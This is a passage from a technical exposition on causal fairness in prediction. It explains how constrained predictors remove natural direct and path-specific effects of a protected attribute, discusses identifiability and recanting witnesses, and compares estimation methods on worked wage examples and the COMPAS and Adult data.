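d(w) = Σₘ (γ(m|1, w) − γ(m|0, w))² / γ(m|1, w),

which is zero when the mediators have the same distribution in both groups and grows as the distributions separate. The average of k for people with A = 1 is 1/π(1|w) if we use their own mediator distribution and (1 + d(w))/π(1|w) if we use the one under A = 0. Since f* subtracts θ(f0)/E[k²] times k, the indirect effect changes by

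θ(f0) × E[d(W)/π(1|W)] / E[k²].

In the wage example d is 0.67, and the formula gives 2 × 1.33/5.33 = 0.5. The change in the indirect effect always has the same sign as the direct effect that the constraint removes, but is smaller in magnitude because E[k²] includes E[d(W)/π(1|W)] and other positive terms. Removing the direct effect therefore enlarges the indirect effect when both favour the same group, as they do here, and shrinks it or even reverses its sign when they favour different groups.

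Removing the direct effect can change the indirect effect by nearly as much. Suppose 98% of men have a degree and everything else stays the same. Then E[k²] is 66, and the excess risk is only 0.06. The predicted wage of men without a degree, who are now 1% of the population, falls from 12 to 9.58, and no other prediction changes by more than 7 cents. The direct effect is now zero, but the indirect effect has risen from 3.12 to 5.00, so the total effect has only fallen from 5.12 to 5.00. Overlap has to extend to the mediators because, if every man had a degree, a predictor could meet the limit just by lowering its prediction for men without one, which no real person would receive.

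How much of this counts as a rise in the indirect effect depends on the definition. Pearl's indirect effect holds A at 0 and shifts only the mediators, so it uses the value of a degree to women. That value is still 4 dollars, so the effect stays at 1.6. The other 0.5 is the gap between men and women averaged over men's education, 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 1.00. An analyst who had coded women as 1 would call this gap a direct effect and would find that f* breaks the limit.

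Plecko and Bareinboim proposed a second requirement, causal predictive parity, that rules such changes out. It requires the attribute to have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome along each permitted path. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* restates this requirement in terms of slopes for continuous attributes such as age. At every value of the inputs, the predictor must have zero slope in the attribute and the same slope in the mediator as the outcome has. The paper's first theorem is that both conditions can hold only if the attribute and the mediator do not interact in the outcome, meaning that the mediator's slope is the same at every level of the attribute. If that slope varies, a predictor that does not depend on the attribute cannot match it at every level.

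In the same paper, Edström and colleagues simulated an outcome that falls by 1 for each unit of the attribute and rises by 1 for each unit of a mediator and of a correlated covariate. They trained neural networks with a penalty on the direct path alone. The slope in the attribute rose by 1, to about zero, while the slopes in the mediator and the covariate fell by about 0.5 each. The networks used these two variables, which are correlated with the attribute, to replace part of the lost information. The indirect effect fell because the direct effect was negative. The penalty is stricter than a limit on the NDE because it applies at every input, but the indirect effect moved in the same direction as in the formula above.

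A user who wants to keep the average indirect effect unchanged can add a second linear constraint, even when A and M interact. In the wage example, the best predictor is then 11 + 4M for both men and women. Its excess risk is 1.00, which is 0.25 higher than without the second constraint.

### Choosing which paths to forbid

With more than one mediator, the user has more to decide than whether to forbid the direct path. Let L be a second mediator, equal to 1 for people in a managerial post. Sex may influence who gets such a post, and so may a degree. Four paths now lead from A to Y:

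- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → M → L → Y

A path-specific effect is the average change in the outcome when A switches from 0 to 1 along a chosen set of paths and stays at 0 along the rest. Pearl introduced these effects in the paper that defined the NDE and described them as the result of deactivating some paths.

Which paths to forbid depends on which mechanisms one considers unfair. Someone who thinks that employers unfairly favour men for promotion, but that a degree is a fair reason for higher pay, would forbid A → Y and A → L → Y. Someone who thinks that universities favour men, but that employers fill managerial posts fairly given a person's degree, would forbid A → Y and both paths through M.

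Whenever the direct path is among the forbidden ones, the weight has the same form as before:

k = (2A − 1)/π(A|W) × a product of mediator ratios.

Each ratio is the probability of the mediator's value given its other causes and A = 0, divided by its probability given those causes and the person's actual A. Only mediators that must have the distribution they would have under A = 0 need a ratio. For example, if the user forbids A → Y and A → L → Y, men's degrees must follow women's distribution, but men's posts may depend on sex and degree as they really do. Men's actual posts already have the right distribution given their degrees, so L needs no ratio.

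In an extended version of the wage example, the probability of a managerial post is 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.2M, and f0 = 10 + 2A + 4M + 5L. The direct effect of A is 2, the effect through L alone is 2, the effect through M alone is 1.6, and the effect through M and then L is 0.4.

| Forbidden paths | Mediators with a ratio | Effect to remove | E[k²] | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | M and L | 2 | 7.60 | 0.53 |
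| A → Y, A → L → Y | M | 4 | 5.33 | 3.00 |
| A → Y and both through M | L | 4 | 5.73 | 2.79 |
| All four | none | 6 | 4.00 | 9.00 |

Forbidding more paths usually removes a larger effect. It also drops ratios from the weight, which here makes the weights more even. The larger effect and the more even weights both raise the excess risk. The second and third limits remove effects of the same size and differ only in how spread out their weights are.

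Forbidding all four paths limits the total effect but still lets the predictor use the mediators. This is a large improvement on the ATE limit described earlier, under which the predictor could use only A and W. With no covariates, the best predictor under that earlier limit predicts 15 dollars for everyone, and its excess risk relative to the same f0 is 18.6, compared with 9 when all four paths are forbidden.

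### When the direct path is allowed

Nabi and Benkeser also give the weight for the opposite case, in which the direct path is permitted and some of the others are not:

k = (1 − A)/π(0|W) × (a product of mediator ratios − 1).

The ratios now belong to the mediators whose own arrow from A lies on a forbidden path, and they have A = 1 on top. If the user forbids only the two paths through M, for example, M has a ratio but L does not, because L changes only in response to M. The factor 1 − A makes the weight zero for everyone with A = 1, so the whole correction falls on the other group. (Assumption A2, that the gradient is non-zero almost everywhere, fails here, but the geometric derivation of f* still holds.)

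Suppose the user forbids only A → L → Y. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies this effect, which runs "solely and directly" through the second mediator. In the wage example, it is the average change in women's predicted wages if women were as likely as men with the same education to hold a managerial post. The effect is 2, and removing it gives an excess risk of 2.14. The predicted premium for a managerial post falls from 5 dollars to −0.36 among women without a degree and from 5 to 1.43 among women with one. For men, it stays at 5 dollars. Few users who object to biased promotions would intend this correction. If they had coded women as 1, it would have changed men's predictions and not women's.

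### Binary outcomes

If Y is 0 or 1 and the loss is cross-entropy, any of these weights can be used in the quadratic equation for f_λ. If the limit is on the log-odds scale, the solution is again linear in the weight, f0 − λk, for every set of paths whose effect can be computed from data. Nabi and Benkeser take this as a hint that each loss may have a "canonical" form of the constraint, for which the best correction is linear.

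In an example where the outcome is promotion, the degree rates are the same as in the first wage example and there is no second mediator. The predictor f0 gives probabilities of 0.2 for women without a degree, 0.5 for women with one, 0.3 for men without one and 0.6 for men with one. The NDE is 0.10. The log-odds limit requires λ = 0.018, which has to be found by a search, and the predictions become 0.236, 0.536, 0.227 and 0.588, in the same order. The average effect on the log-odds is now zero and the NDE on the probability is 0.003. The two scales nearly agree here, but they can differ more when some of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

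### The recanting witness

The effects along some sets of paths cannot be estimated from any data. Suppose a user objects to paying people more for a degree as such, but accepts that a degree helps people get a managerial post. This user would forbid A → M → Y and permit A → M → L → Y. The effect along the forbidden path compares a woman's actual wage with the wage she would have if she were paid as though she had the education she would have had as a man, while her post still reflected her actual education. This effect depends on M(1) and M(0) for the same person, and nobody ever observes both.

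Pearl gave an example of this kind, remarked that the conditions for identifying path-specific effects in general are much stricter than for direct and indirect effects, and asked whether a simple rule could tell which path-specific effects can be identified. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives such a rule. It calls a variable a recanting witness if A influences it and a path outside the chosen set branches off there from a path in the set. The variable has to behave as if A were 1 along one branch and 0 along the other, like a witness who changes their story. The effect cannot be identified if there is a recanting witness, but it can be if there is none and the errors in the structural equations are independent.

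The proof constructs two populations that would give identical results in any randomized trial of A, M or L, alone or in combination. In both, M equals 1 for two thirds of people under A = 0 and for one third under A = 1. In the first population, switching A from 0 to 1 changes everyone's M, from 0 to 1 for a third of people and from 1 to 0 for the other two thirds. In the second, M is always 1 for a third, always 0 for a third, and changes from 1 to 0 for the remaining third. L is a copy of M, and Y is 0 only if M, L and a fair coin flip are all 0. The populations differ when Y depends directly on the value M would take under one value of A, while L copies the value M would take under the other. In the first population, M(0) and M(1) are never both 0, so Y is never 0. In the second, they are both 0 for a third of people, so Y is 0 with probability 1/6.

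*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the rule in terms of arrows: each arrow out of A may carry only one value of A. The graph with two mediators has three arrows out of A, to Y, M and L, and each can carry 0 or 1. Excluding the case in which all three carry 0 leaves seven sets of paths that a user can forbid. The four paths can be combined in 15 ways, but the other eight combinations each forbid only one of A → M → Y and A → M → L → Y. A user must therefore forbid both paths through M or neither.

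Avin and colleagues mention one exception, linear models. In the wage example, M adds 4 dollars to f0 whatever the value of L, so the effect along A → M → Y is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, however M(0) and M(1) are related. But a limit has to apply to every candidate predictor, and most of them contain interactions between M and L. The exception would help only if the user also required f to be additive in the two mediators, and then f* would no longer be the best of all functions of the inputs.

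Another option is to limit a different effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) works with the same four paths and notes that the two through the first mediator cannot be separated without stronger assumptions. Recanting-twin effects replace the witness along one of the branches with a "twin", a random draw from the witness's distribution. In the simplest version, the draw is independent of the person's own M given the covariates. Only the separate distributions of M(0) and M(1) then matter, and in Avin and colleagues' two populations the probability that Y is 0 becomes 1/9 in both. Such an effect is again a weighted average of predictions, with weights that can be computed from data, so the formula for f* would apply. However, the limit would no longer concern the effect of a person's own education along each path.

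Even without a recanting witness, identification depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that the conditions that would guarantee identification do not hold in two well-known path-specific experiments on the Adult census data, one of them by Nabi and Shpitser.

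## Other predictors and training methods that meet the same limits

An analyst who wants A to have no effect on the prediction can get there without estimating any weights. Three simple predictors do it:

- Leave A out and train on the other inputs alone.
- Train f0 with A as an input, then set A to a reference value, such as 0, for everyone.
- Train f0 with A as an input, then give everyone the average of f0 at A = 1 and f0 at A = 0, weighted by the population shares of the two groups.

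None of these predictions changes when only A changes and the other inputs stay the same, so the difference inside the NDE formula is zero for every m and w, and the NDE is zero. The ATE is also zero if A does not cause any of the other inputs. If the inputs include mediators, A still affects the prediction through them.

The table compares the three with f*. The NDE columns use the first wage example, where the mediator is a degree. The ATE column uses another made-up population. The outcome is again an hourly wage, and W is the region a person comes from, with half the people from the north and half from the south. The group with A = 1 makes up half of the northerners and a fifth of the southerners. For this group, f0 predicts a wage 2 dollars higher than the other group's in the north and 4 dollars higher in the south, so the ATE is 3 dollars.

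| Predictor | Excess risk (ATE example) | Excess risk (NDE example) | Remaining indirect effect (NDE example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f* | 1.76 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| A left out | 1.78 | 0.83 | 1.93 |
| Average over A | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| A set to 0 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.6 |

Leaving A out always gives the most accurate predictor of the three simple options, because it gives the best predictor that ignores A, and the other two options also ignore A after training.

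Setting A to a reference value can work poorly because the excess risk depends on the value chosen. In the ATE example, the excess risk is 2.60 with A set to 0 but 7.40 with A set to 1, since most people then get a prediction meant for the smaller group. With A set to 0, the predictions are 0.90 dollars too low on average. Adding 0.90 to all of them cuts the excess risk to 1.79 and leaves the ATE at zero. In the NDE example, correcting the average in the same way turns 10 + 4M into 11 + 4M, the predictor that averaging gives.

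### How much f* saves

f* can't cost more than leaving A out, because leaving A out is one way to meet the limit. For the ATE, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality proves this directly and also shows when the saving is negligible. The inequality is (E[UV])² ≤ E[U²] E[V²] for any two random variables U and V.

Let Δ(w) = f0(1, w) − f0(0, w) and q(w) = π(1|w)π(0|w). A predictor without A gives everyone with covariates w the average of f0 among them, so its excess risk is E[qΔ²]. The excess risk of f* is (E[Δ])²/E[k²], and E[k²] = E[1/π(1|W) + 1/π(0|W)] = E[1/q]. With U = √q Δ and V = 1/√q, the inequality becomes

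(E[Δ])² ≤ E[qΔ²] E[1/q],

and dividing both sides by E[1/q] gives the result.

The two sides are equal when qΔ is the same at every w, most simply when the effect is the same for everyone and the propensity doesn't vary with W. The saving is also small if the effect is larger where one group is scarce. In the table, for example, qΔ is 0.50 in the north and 0.64 in the south, and f* saves only 0.02.

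If the 4-dollar effect were in the north and the 2-dollar effect in the south, leaving A out would raise the mean squared error by 2.32, and f* would still raise it by 1.76. If the effects were 3 dollars in the north and −3 dollars in the south, the ATE would already be zero, so f* would equal f0 and add no error, while leaving A out would add 1.85.

f* achieves this lower excess risk by keeping differences between the groups that cancel out. It would be hard to justify in the original ATE example, where it predicts 0.34 dollars less for the group with A = 1 in the north and 0.34 dollars more in the south. Leaving A out removes both differences, increases excess risk by 0.02, and does not require knowing a person's A when making a prediction.

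### Proxy use

Leaving A out has a drawback when the other inputs are correlated with it. In the wage example, f0 = 10 + 2A + 4M. A predictor trained on M alone learns

E[Y | M] = 10 + 4M + 2 P(A = 1 | M).

Men make up a third of the people without a degree and three quarters of those with one. The predictions are therefore 10.67 and 15.50, and the premium for a degree rises from 4 dollars to 4.83. The extra 0.83 is the direct effect of sex, 2 dollars, times the difference of 0.42 in the share of men, and is not an effect of education. The degree acts as a proxy for being a man. This is an example of omitted-variable bias, in which the variables in a regression absorb part of the effect of an omitted variable they are correlated with.

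When A has strong proxies, leaving it out barely reduces its total effect on the predictions. Suppose that 98% of men and 2% of women have a degree. The total effect of sex on f0 is then 5.84 dollars. Leaving sex out makes the NDE zero but raises the degree premium to 5.92 dollars, so the total effect falls only to 5.68 dollars. The excess risk is 0.08, which is small because the predictions have changed little.

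Averaging avoids this because the model learns the separate contributions of sex and education before the analyst removes sex. The degree premium stays at 4 dollars and the total effect falls to 3.84. The excess risk is higher, at 1.00, and the method relies on good estimates for the few men without degrees and the few women with them. Lindholm and others proposed such a scheme for insurance pricing. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* uses a version of it as a benchmark, replacing each person's attribute with the population average.

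f* does not avoid proxy use either, and in the first wage example it leaves a larger indirect effect than any of the simple predictors. A user who objects to proxies should therefore average over A or add the second constraint described earlier, which gives the same predictor here.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Nabi and Shpitser's method builds the limit into maximum likelihood, which fits a model by finding the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It has four steps:

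1. Write down a model for each part of the data that matters, such as Y given A, M and W, and M given A and W.
2. Choose a formula that estimates the forbidden effect from these models, and a lower and upper bound for it.
3. Find the parameters with the highest likelihood among those that keep the estimate within the bounds.
4. Predict outcomes for new people with the constrained models.

The third step produces what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one that keeps the effect within the bounds. This complicates the fourth step, because new people come from the real world. If the constraint has changed the model for prior convictions, for example, a new defendant's actual convictions do not come from the fair world's distribution. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the actual value of any variable whose model the constraint has changed, and average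 over the values it could take in the fair world. The prediction then depends only on A and W if the formula uses the models for Y and M, and only on W if it also uses the propensity.

f* needs no such step, since it meets the limit in the real population and can use everything known about a person.

The choice of formula has a large effect on accuracy. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) compares four formulas on simulated data with a natural direct effect of 2.19, which it limits to between −0.05 and 0.05. The mean squared error was 1.00 without the limit and ranged from 2.80 to 5.01 with it. The formula that used all three models gave the fair world closest to the real one, but its error was 4.87 because its predictions ignored so much information.

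If the model is wrong, the limit can also fail to constrain the actual effect. In one of Nabi and Shpitser's simulations, the true effect was about 3. They deliberately fitted an incorrect outcome model and constrained the effect computed from it to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. When they checked the result with an estimator that remains valid if any two of the three models are correct, the estimated effect was 3.07.

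### Results on the COMPAS and Adult data

In the COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser forbade only the direct path from race to reoffending. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The estimate was 1.3 without a limit, and they restricted it to between 0.95 and 1.05. Their model was a Bayesian method that draws many sets of decision trees at random, and they imposed the limit by rejecting every draw that broke it. Accuracy on the test set was 67.8% without the limit, 66.4% with it, and 64.0% when they left race out.

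They take this as evidence that constraining the effect is better than dropping an informative feature. The order agrees with the theory, but the 3.8-point loss from dropping race looks too large. Nabi and colleagues put the direct effect at 0.044. If that is about right for everyone, dropping race moves each prediction by at most about 4 points. This could change the yes-or-no prediction only for people with a probability between about 0.46 and 0.54, and each of them would have a chance of a correct prediction at most 9 points lower. Even if this happened to a fifth of all defendants, accuracy would fall by less than 2 points. Either the effect varies a lot between defendants, or much of the loss comes from the fitting method or the particular test set.

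Nabi and Shpitser also estimated the direct effect of race on Northpointe's own COMPAS scores and got an odds ratio of 2.1, even though the scores do not use race as an input. Leaving A out guarantees an NDE of zero only if the analyst lists every input as a covariate or a mediator. Their analysis includes age, sex and prior convictions, but Northpointe also uses factors such as family history and social status, so any effect of race through those factors counts as direct.

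The Adult data set, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, holds census records for 48,842 people. The usual task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser took sex as the protected attribute and forbade its direct effect and every path through marital status. They allowed paths from sex through education, occupation, working hours and type of employer. The odds ratio along the forbidden paths was 3.16, which means a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex and marital status were what they would be for a man.

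Limiting the odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting a low income would be more accurate, and it would meet any limit. Accuracy probably fell mainly because the fourth step of the method discards a person's actual education, occupation and hours, so the drop is not a fair measure of the effect of the limit itself.

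A model trained without sex as an input was as accurate as the unconstrained model (82%), but it doesn't meet this limit because marital status is still an input and carries part of the forbidden effect.

### Making the effect a parameter

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser set out to fix two weaknesses of the original method. Its search for the best parameters is difficult, and its predictions waste information.

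The search is difficult because the forbidden effect is usually a complicated function of many parameters. Their solution is to rewrite the outcome model so that the effect becomes a parameter of its own. Suppose a degree adds 4 dollars to a woman's wage and 5 dollars to a man's, so that f0 = 10 + 2A + 4M + AM. With 20% of women holding a degree, the NDE is 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 dollars, which is not the value of any coefficient. The same function can also take the form

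f0 = (4M + AM) − (0.8 + 0.2A) + 10.8 + 2.2A.

The second bracket is the average of the first over M's distribution among women. The two brackets therefore cancel in the NDE, leaving only the last coefficient, 2.2. An analyst can set this coefficient to zero and fit the rest with standard software. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser prove that such a form exists for every identifiable set of forbidden paths that includes the direct path.

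If the analyst leaves the distributions of W and M unchanged, uses a flexible outcome model, and assumes normal errors with constant variance, the result is f*, because maximizing the likelihood then means minimizing the mean squared error subject to the same limit.

To use more of the information, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser treat the outcomes of new people as missing data and fit the models to old and new records together, which requires refitting whenever someone new arrives. They also let the constraint change the distribution of W by giving each person in the data a weight and choosing the weights together with the other parameters. In this "hybrid" version, the prediction can use a person's actual A, M and W.

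In simulated data sets of 5,000 people, with a fifth of the outcomes missing, all the methods kept the NDE between −0.05 and 0.05 in the fair world.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 |
| Original constrained maximum likelihood | 3.50 |
| Effect as a parameter | 3.38 |
| Hybrid | 1.17 |
| Hybrid with the effect as a parameter | 1.57 |

The hybrid's error is remarkably low, but this test measures its NDE in the fair world, where the weights have changed the population. In the real population, any predictor with an NDE of s has an excess risk of at least (2.19 − s)²/E[k²]. The hybrid's excess risk is 0.17, so its real NDE could be 0.05 only if E[k²] were at least 27. In the wage example E[k²] is 5.33, and with that value here the real NDE would be at least 1.25. Unless overlap in the simulation was poor, the hybrid therefore met much of the limit by changing the population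 rather than the predictions. Anyone using it should recompute the effect with the original, unweighted data.

Nabi and colleagues later compared constrained maximum likelihood with estimates of f* on the COMPAS data, and f* ranked defendants by risk more accurately.

### Penalties and multipliers

Neural networks and boosted trees learn by gradient descent, which changes the model in small steps that reduce the loss. The easiest way to limit an effect in such a model is to add a penalty to the loss, but the form of the penalty determines whether the effect can reach zero.

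With a squared penalty, training minimizes the risk plus cθ(f)², where the analyst chooses c. For a fully flexible model under squared error, the remaining effect is θ(f0)/(1 + cE[k²]). In the wage example, this is 0.32 dollars for c = 1 and 0.04 dollars for c = 10, and no finite c reduces it to zero. A penalty of c|θ(f)| removes the effect completely once c is at least the multiplier for f*, which is 0.75 in this example. With a smaller c, some of the effect remains.

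The analyst can also learn the multiplier during training. In each round, the analyst updates the model to reduce R(f) + λθ(f), then adds a small multiple of the current θ(f) to λ. λ therefore rises while the effect is positive, which puts more weight on reducing it, and falls if the effect becomes negative. These updates move λ towards the value that maximizes the dual function, which is the correct multiplier.

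In the wage example, suppose the model trains fully in each round and λ changes by 0.2 times the effect. The effect then falls from 2 dollars to 0.93, 0.44 and 0.20 in the first three rounds. If λ changed by more than 0.75 times the effect, the procedure would overshoot further each round and never settle. With a real network, the effect falls less regularly because the loss has many local minima and training estimates θ(f) from small batches of data.

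Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, designed a penalty for training a predictor that does not take A as an input. The penalty is meant to stop the other inputs from acting as proxies for A and absorbing its direct effect.

One method first estimates b, the probability that A = 1 given a person's other inputs. In the wage example, b is 1/3 for people without a degree and 3/4 for people with one. The method then regresses the outcome on b and A. In the example, the slope in b is 9.6 and the coefficient for A is 2. The slope shows how wages rise with b among people of the same sex. A predictor that leaves sex out has a slope of 11.6, because b then also serves as an estimate of a person's sex.

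During training, the method repeats this regression on the model's current predictions. It penalizes a slope steeper than 9.6 and any remaining dependence on A. In the example, this lowers the degree premium from 4.83 dollars back towards 4. If the direct effect varies with b, the method adds higher powers of b and uses the average of the two groups' curves as its target.

Using the single number b in place of all the inputs makes the regression fast enough to repeat at every step, but Di Stefano and colleagues must assume that the direct effect is about the same for everyone with the same b. They penalize a controlled direct effect averaged over the inputs of the whole population, whereas the NDE uses the mediators' distribution under A = 0. They tested the method with logistic regression and boosted trees on synthetic data, the Adult data and private credit records, and report small losses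 in performance. The method needs A only for training, which helps lenders because A is often hard to obtain for new applicants.

Other penalties enforce different criteria. For example, *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) penalizes dependence between the prediction and an unwanted attribute among people with the same outcome, rather than limiting the ATE or NDE.

### Keeping permitted paths at full strength

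Plecko and Bareinboim's causal predictive parity requires permitted paths to have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome, which rules out proxy use by definition. In the wage example, the degree premium must stay at 4 dollars. Averaging over A and setting A to 0 both meet this requirement, but f* and leaving A out do not.

Edström and colleagues prove that no such predictor exists when the attribute and the mediator interact. They also prove that, without an interaction, setting the attribute to a fixed value in f0 always gives one.

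For cases with interactions, they propose "fair tuning", which lets the user choose a compromise. It starts with an unconstrained neural network and makes a copy. Training then changes the copy to minimize the sum of three terms:

- the difference between its predictions and those of the original network
- the size of its slopes along forbidden paths
- the difference between its slopes and the original's along permitted paths.

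The user sets the weights of the last two terms. The copy is less likely to overfit because it learns from the original network's predictions rather than from the outcomes.

In their linear simulation, without interactions, larger weights brought both sets of slopes closer to their targets. In a second simulation, where the outcome was the product of the attribute, a mediator and a covariate, plus noise, improving one set of slopes made the other worse. Replacing the attribute with its average worked well in the linear simulation but predicted badly in the second. The attribute's average was zero, so the predicted product was close to zero for everyone.

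They also applied the methods to the COMPAS data, forbidding the direct effects of race, sex and age together but permitting paths through prior offences and the degree of the charge. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled data sets. Lower slope errors are better.

| Method | Accuracy | Slope along forbidden paths | Slope error along permitted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
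| Fair tuning, equal weights | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, smaller weight on permitted paths | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on forbidden paths only | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Attributes set to typical values | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The accuracies of the four constrained methods are within each other's margins of error, so the methods differ mainly in how well they preserve the permitted paths. Keeping those paths nearly intact seems not to have reduced accuracy, though it left a small direct effect. Setting the attributes to fixed values would preserve the permitted slopes perfectly if the fitted network had no interactions, so the error of 0.34 in the last row means that it has substantial ones. On these data, a user can't both remove the direct effect completely and preserve the permitted paths completely.

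For a binary attribute, a small slope does not guarantee a small difference between the groups. Fair tuning with equal weights reduced the average slope for sex to 0.01, but the network's outputs for men and women still differed by 0.11 on the log-odds scale. Edström and colleagues recommend penalizing the difference itself in such cases.

### FairPFN

All the methods so far require the user to say which variables are covariates and which are mediators. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work without this information. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, trained to remove the total effect of a binary protected attribute from predictions about tabular data.

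FairPFN is a transformer trained entirely on synthetic data. For each training example, a program generates a random causal model, with the protected attribute among the initial causes, and draws a data set from it. The program then removes every arrow leading out of the attribute and recomputes the outcomes. The transformer receives the original data, including the biased outcomes, and learns to predict the recomputed ones. Training used about 1.5 million causal models and took three days on a single graphics card. For a new data set, the user only has to mark the protected attribute, and FairPFN makes its predictions without further training.

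On 40% of 600 synthetic data sets, no other method beat FairPFN on both error and remaining ATE. Some of those methods had access to the true causal model. Among the four methods without such access, FairPFN's average rank for removing the effect was 1.88. It lost only when the attribute's sole effect was direct, where the best method was an equally weighted average of the predictions for A = 0 and A = 1. This is consistent with the theory, since with no mediators any predictor that ignores A has an ATE of exactly zero.

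FairPFN offers no such guarantee. Its remaining ATE on the synthetic data was usually small but sometimes reached 0.2 in either direction, mostly on data sets with fewer than 250 people. On the Adult data and a law school admissions data set, the ATE was below 0.01, although Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph to calculate it. The effect on individuals could be much larger. In the Adult data, changing a person's sex and everything it affects moved some predictions by up to 0.2.

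The method also assumes that nothing in the data causes the protected attribute or is a common cause of it and the outcome. When Robertson and colleagues violated this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and left the effect in place. In the law school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. A user can't choose a bound or permit effects along some of the paths, so FairPFN is an alternative only to a zero limit on the total effect.

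Neither Robertson and colleagues nor Edström and colleagues included f* in their comparisons, so its advantage over these newer methods is still theoretical.

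## Estimating the constrained predictor from data

The formula for f* contains f0, the propensity π and, for the NDE, the mediator distribution γ. An analyst has to estimate these nuisance functions. Nabi and colleagues note that the analyst can estimate each one separately with any suitable learner and standard software. We write f̂, π̂ and γ̂ for the estimates, k̂ for the weight computed from them, and f̂* for the resulting predictor.

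### The procedure

For a limit of zero, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fit f̂ by predicting Y from all the inputs, with no limit.
2. Fit π̂ by predicting A from W. For the NDE, also fit γ̂ by predicting M from A and W.
3. Compute the weight k̂ for each person by putting π̂ and γ̂ into the formula for k.
4. Solve for λ, in closed form under squared error and by grid search under cross-entropy.
5. Output f̂* = f̂ − λk̂/2 under squared error, or the root of the quadratic equation under cross-entropy.

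For the ATE under squared error, the solution in step 4 is

λ = 2 Σᵢ {f̂(1, Wᵢ) − f̂(0, Wᵢ)} / Σᵢ {1/π̂(1|Wᵢ) + 1/π̂(0|Wᵢ)},

where both sums run over the people in the sample. The numerator measures the effect of A on f̂. The denominator is the same calculation applied to k̂, as if the weight were a predictor. Let θ̂ be the formula for the constraint value with the sample average in place of the population average and γ̂ in place of γ. Then

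λ = 2 θ̂(f̂) / θ̂(k̂),

which is also the solution that Nabi and colleagues give for the NDE. Under cross-entropy, θ̂ takes the place of the constraint value in the grid search.

If the user has set a bound t instead of zero, the analyst checks θ̂(f̂) before step 4. If it is within the bound, the analyst outputs f̂ unchanged. Otherwise, the analyst chooses λ so that θ̂ equals the nearer bound. When θ̂(f̂) is close to the bound, sampling error can change the result of the check, but this hardly matters because the correction is then close to zero.

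### What must be right for the limit to hold

Under squared error, the procedure gives θ̂(f̂*) = θ̂(f̂) − (λ/2) θ̂(k̂) = 0, exactly and whatever the fitted models.

For the ATE, this means that f̂*(1, W) − f̂*(0, W) averages to exactly zero over the sample. The limit concerns only the output of f̂*, so this holds even if f̂ predicts poorly and π̂ is badly wrong. The effect in the population can differ from zero only because the sample's distribution of W differs from the population's. The sums for λ use only W, so the analyst can reduce this difference by computing them on a larger set of records, including those missing A and Y.

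A very flexible learner can increase the difference. If f̂ has partly memorized its training data, its average effect in that data may not match its average effect among new people. Computing λ on records not used to fit f̂ avoids this.

For the NDE, the estimated mediator distribution under A = 0 must also be right, because θ̂ uses γ̂(m|0, w) to average over the mediators. The estimates of the propensity and the mediator distribution under A = 1 can still be wrong. In the first wage example, 20% of women have a degree and the direct effect of being a man is 2 dollars. If the analyst estimates that 40% of women have a degree and gets everything else right, the true NDE of f̂* is −0.15 dollars instead of zero.

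The same mistake has worse consequences when the direct effect depends on the mediator. Suppose the direct effect is 1 dollar without a degree and 6 dollars with one, so that the NDE is still 2 dollars. The analyst then estimates the NDE at 3 dollars and overcorrects, leaving an NDE of −1.23 dollars.

The lowest risk is harder to achieve because it requires every nuisance function to be right. The estimate f̂ must be close to f0, since f̂* is an adjustment of f̂, and k̂ must be close to k, since moving each prediction in proportion to k removes the effect with the smallest increase in risk.

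Nabi and colleagues tested this by leaving non-linear terms and interactions out of one fitted model at a time. The true ATE was about −1.86 and the true NDE was −2. The limits held well in every case, but the risk stayed above the minimum. The limit on the NDE held even when the mediator model was wrong, which the theory does not guarantee. This is probably because the direct effect in these simulations was the same at every value of the mediator, as in the milder of the two wage examples.

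### Dividing by the mean squared weight

Nabi and Benkeser use a slightly different estimator, which divides by the sample mean of k̂² instead of θ̂(k̂):

f̂* = f̂ − θ̂ k̂ / mean(k̂²).

Here θ̂ can be any estimate of the effect. The two denominators agree in large samples if k̂ is right, because θ(k) = E[k · k]. If k̂ is wrong, they can differ, and the predictor can violate the limit even for the ATE.

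In the regional wage example, the propensity is 0.5 in the north and 0.2 in the south. Suppose the analyst has the right f0 but estimates the propensity from southern records alone and uses 0.2 for everyone.

| Propensity | Denominator | Remaining ATE | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Either | 0 | 1.76 |
| Wrong | θ̂(k̂) = 6.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Wrong | Mean of k̂² = 9.77 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

The correction removes only 64% of the effect when the denominator is the mean squared weight. The excess risk is low because the predictions have changed less than the limit requires.

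With θ̂(k̂) as the denominator, using the wrong propensity only makes the predictions less accurate. Part of the extra error arises because the correction no longer averages to zero, which makes the predictions 0.45 dollars too low on average. Adding 0.45 dollars to every prediction lowers the excess risk to 2.05 and leaves the ATE at zero.

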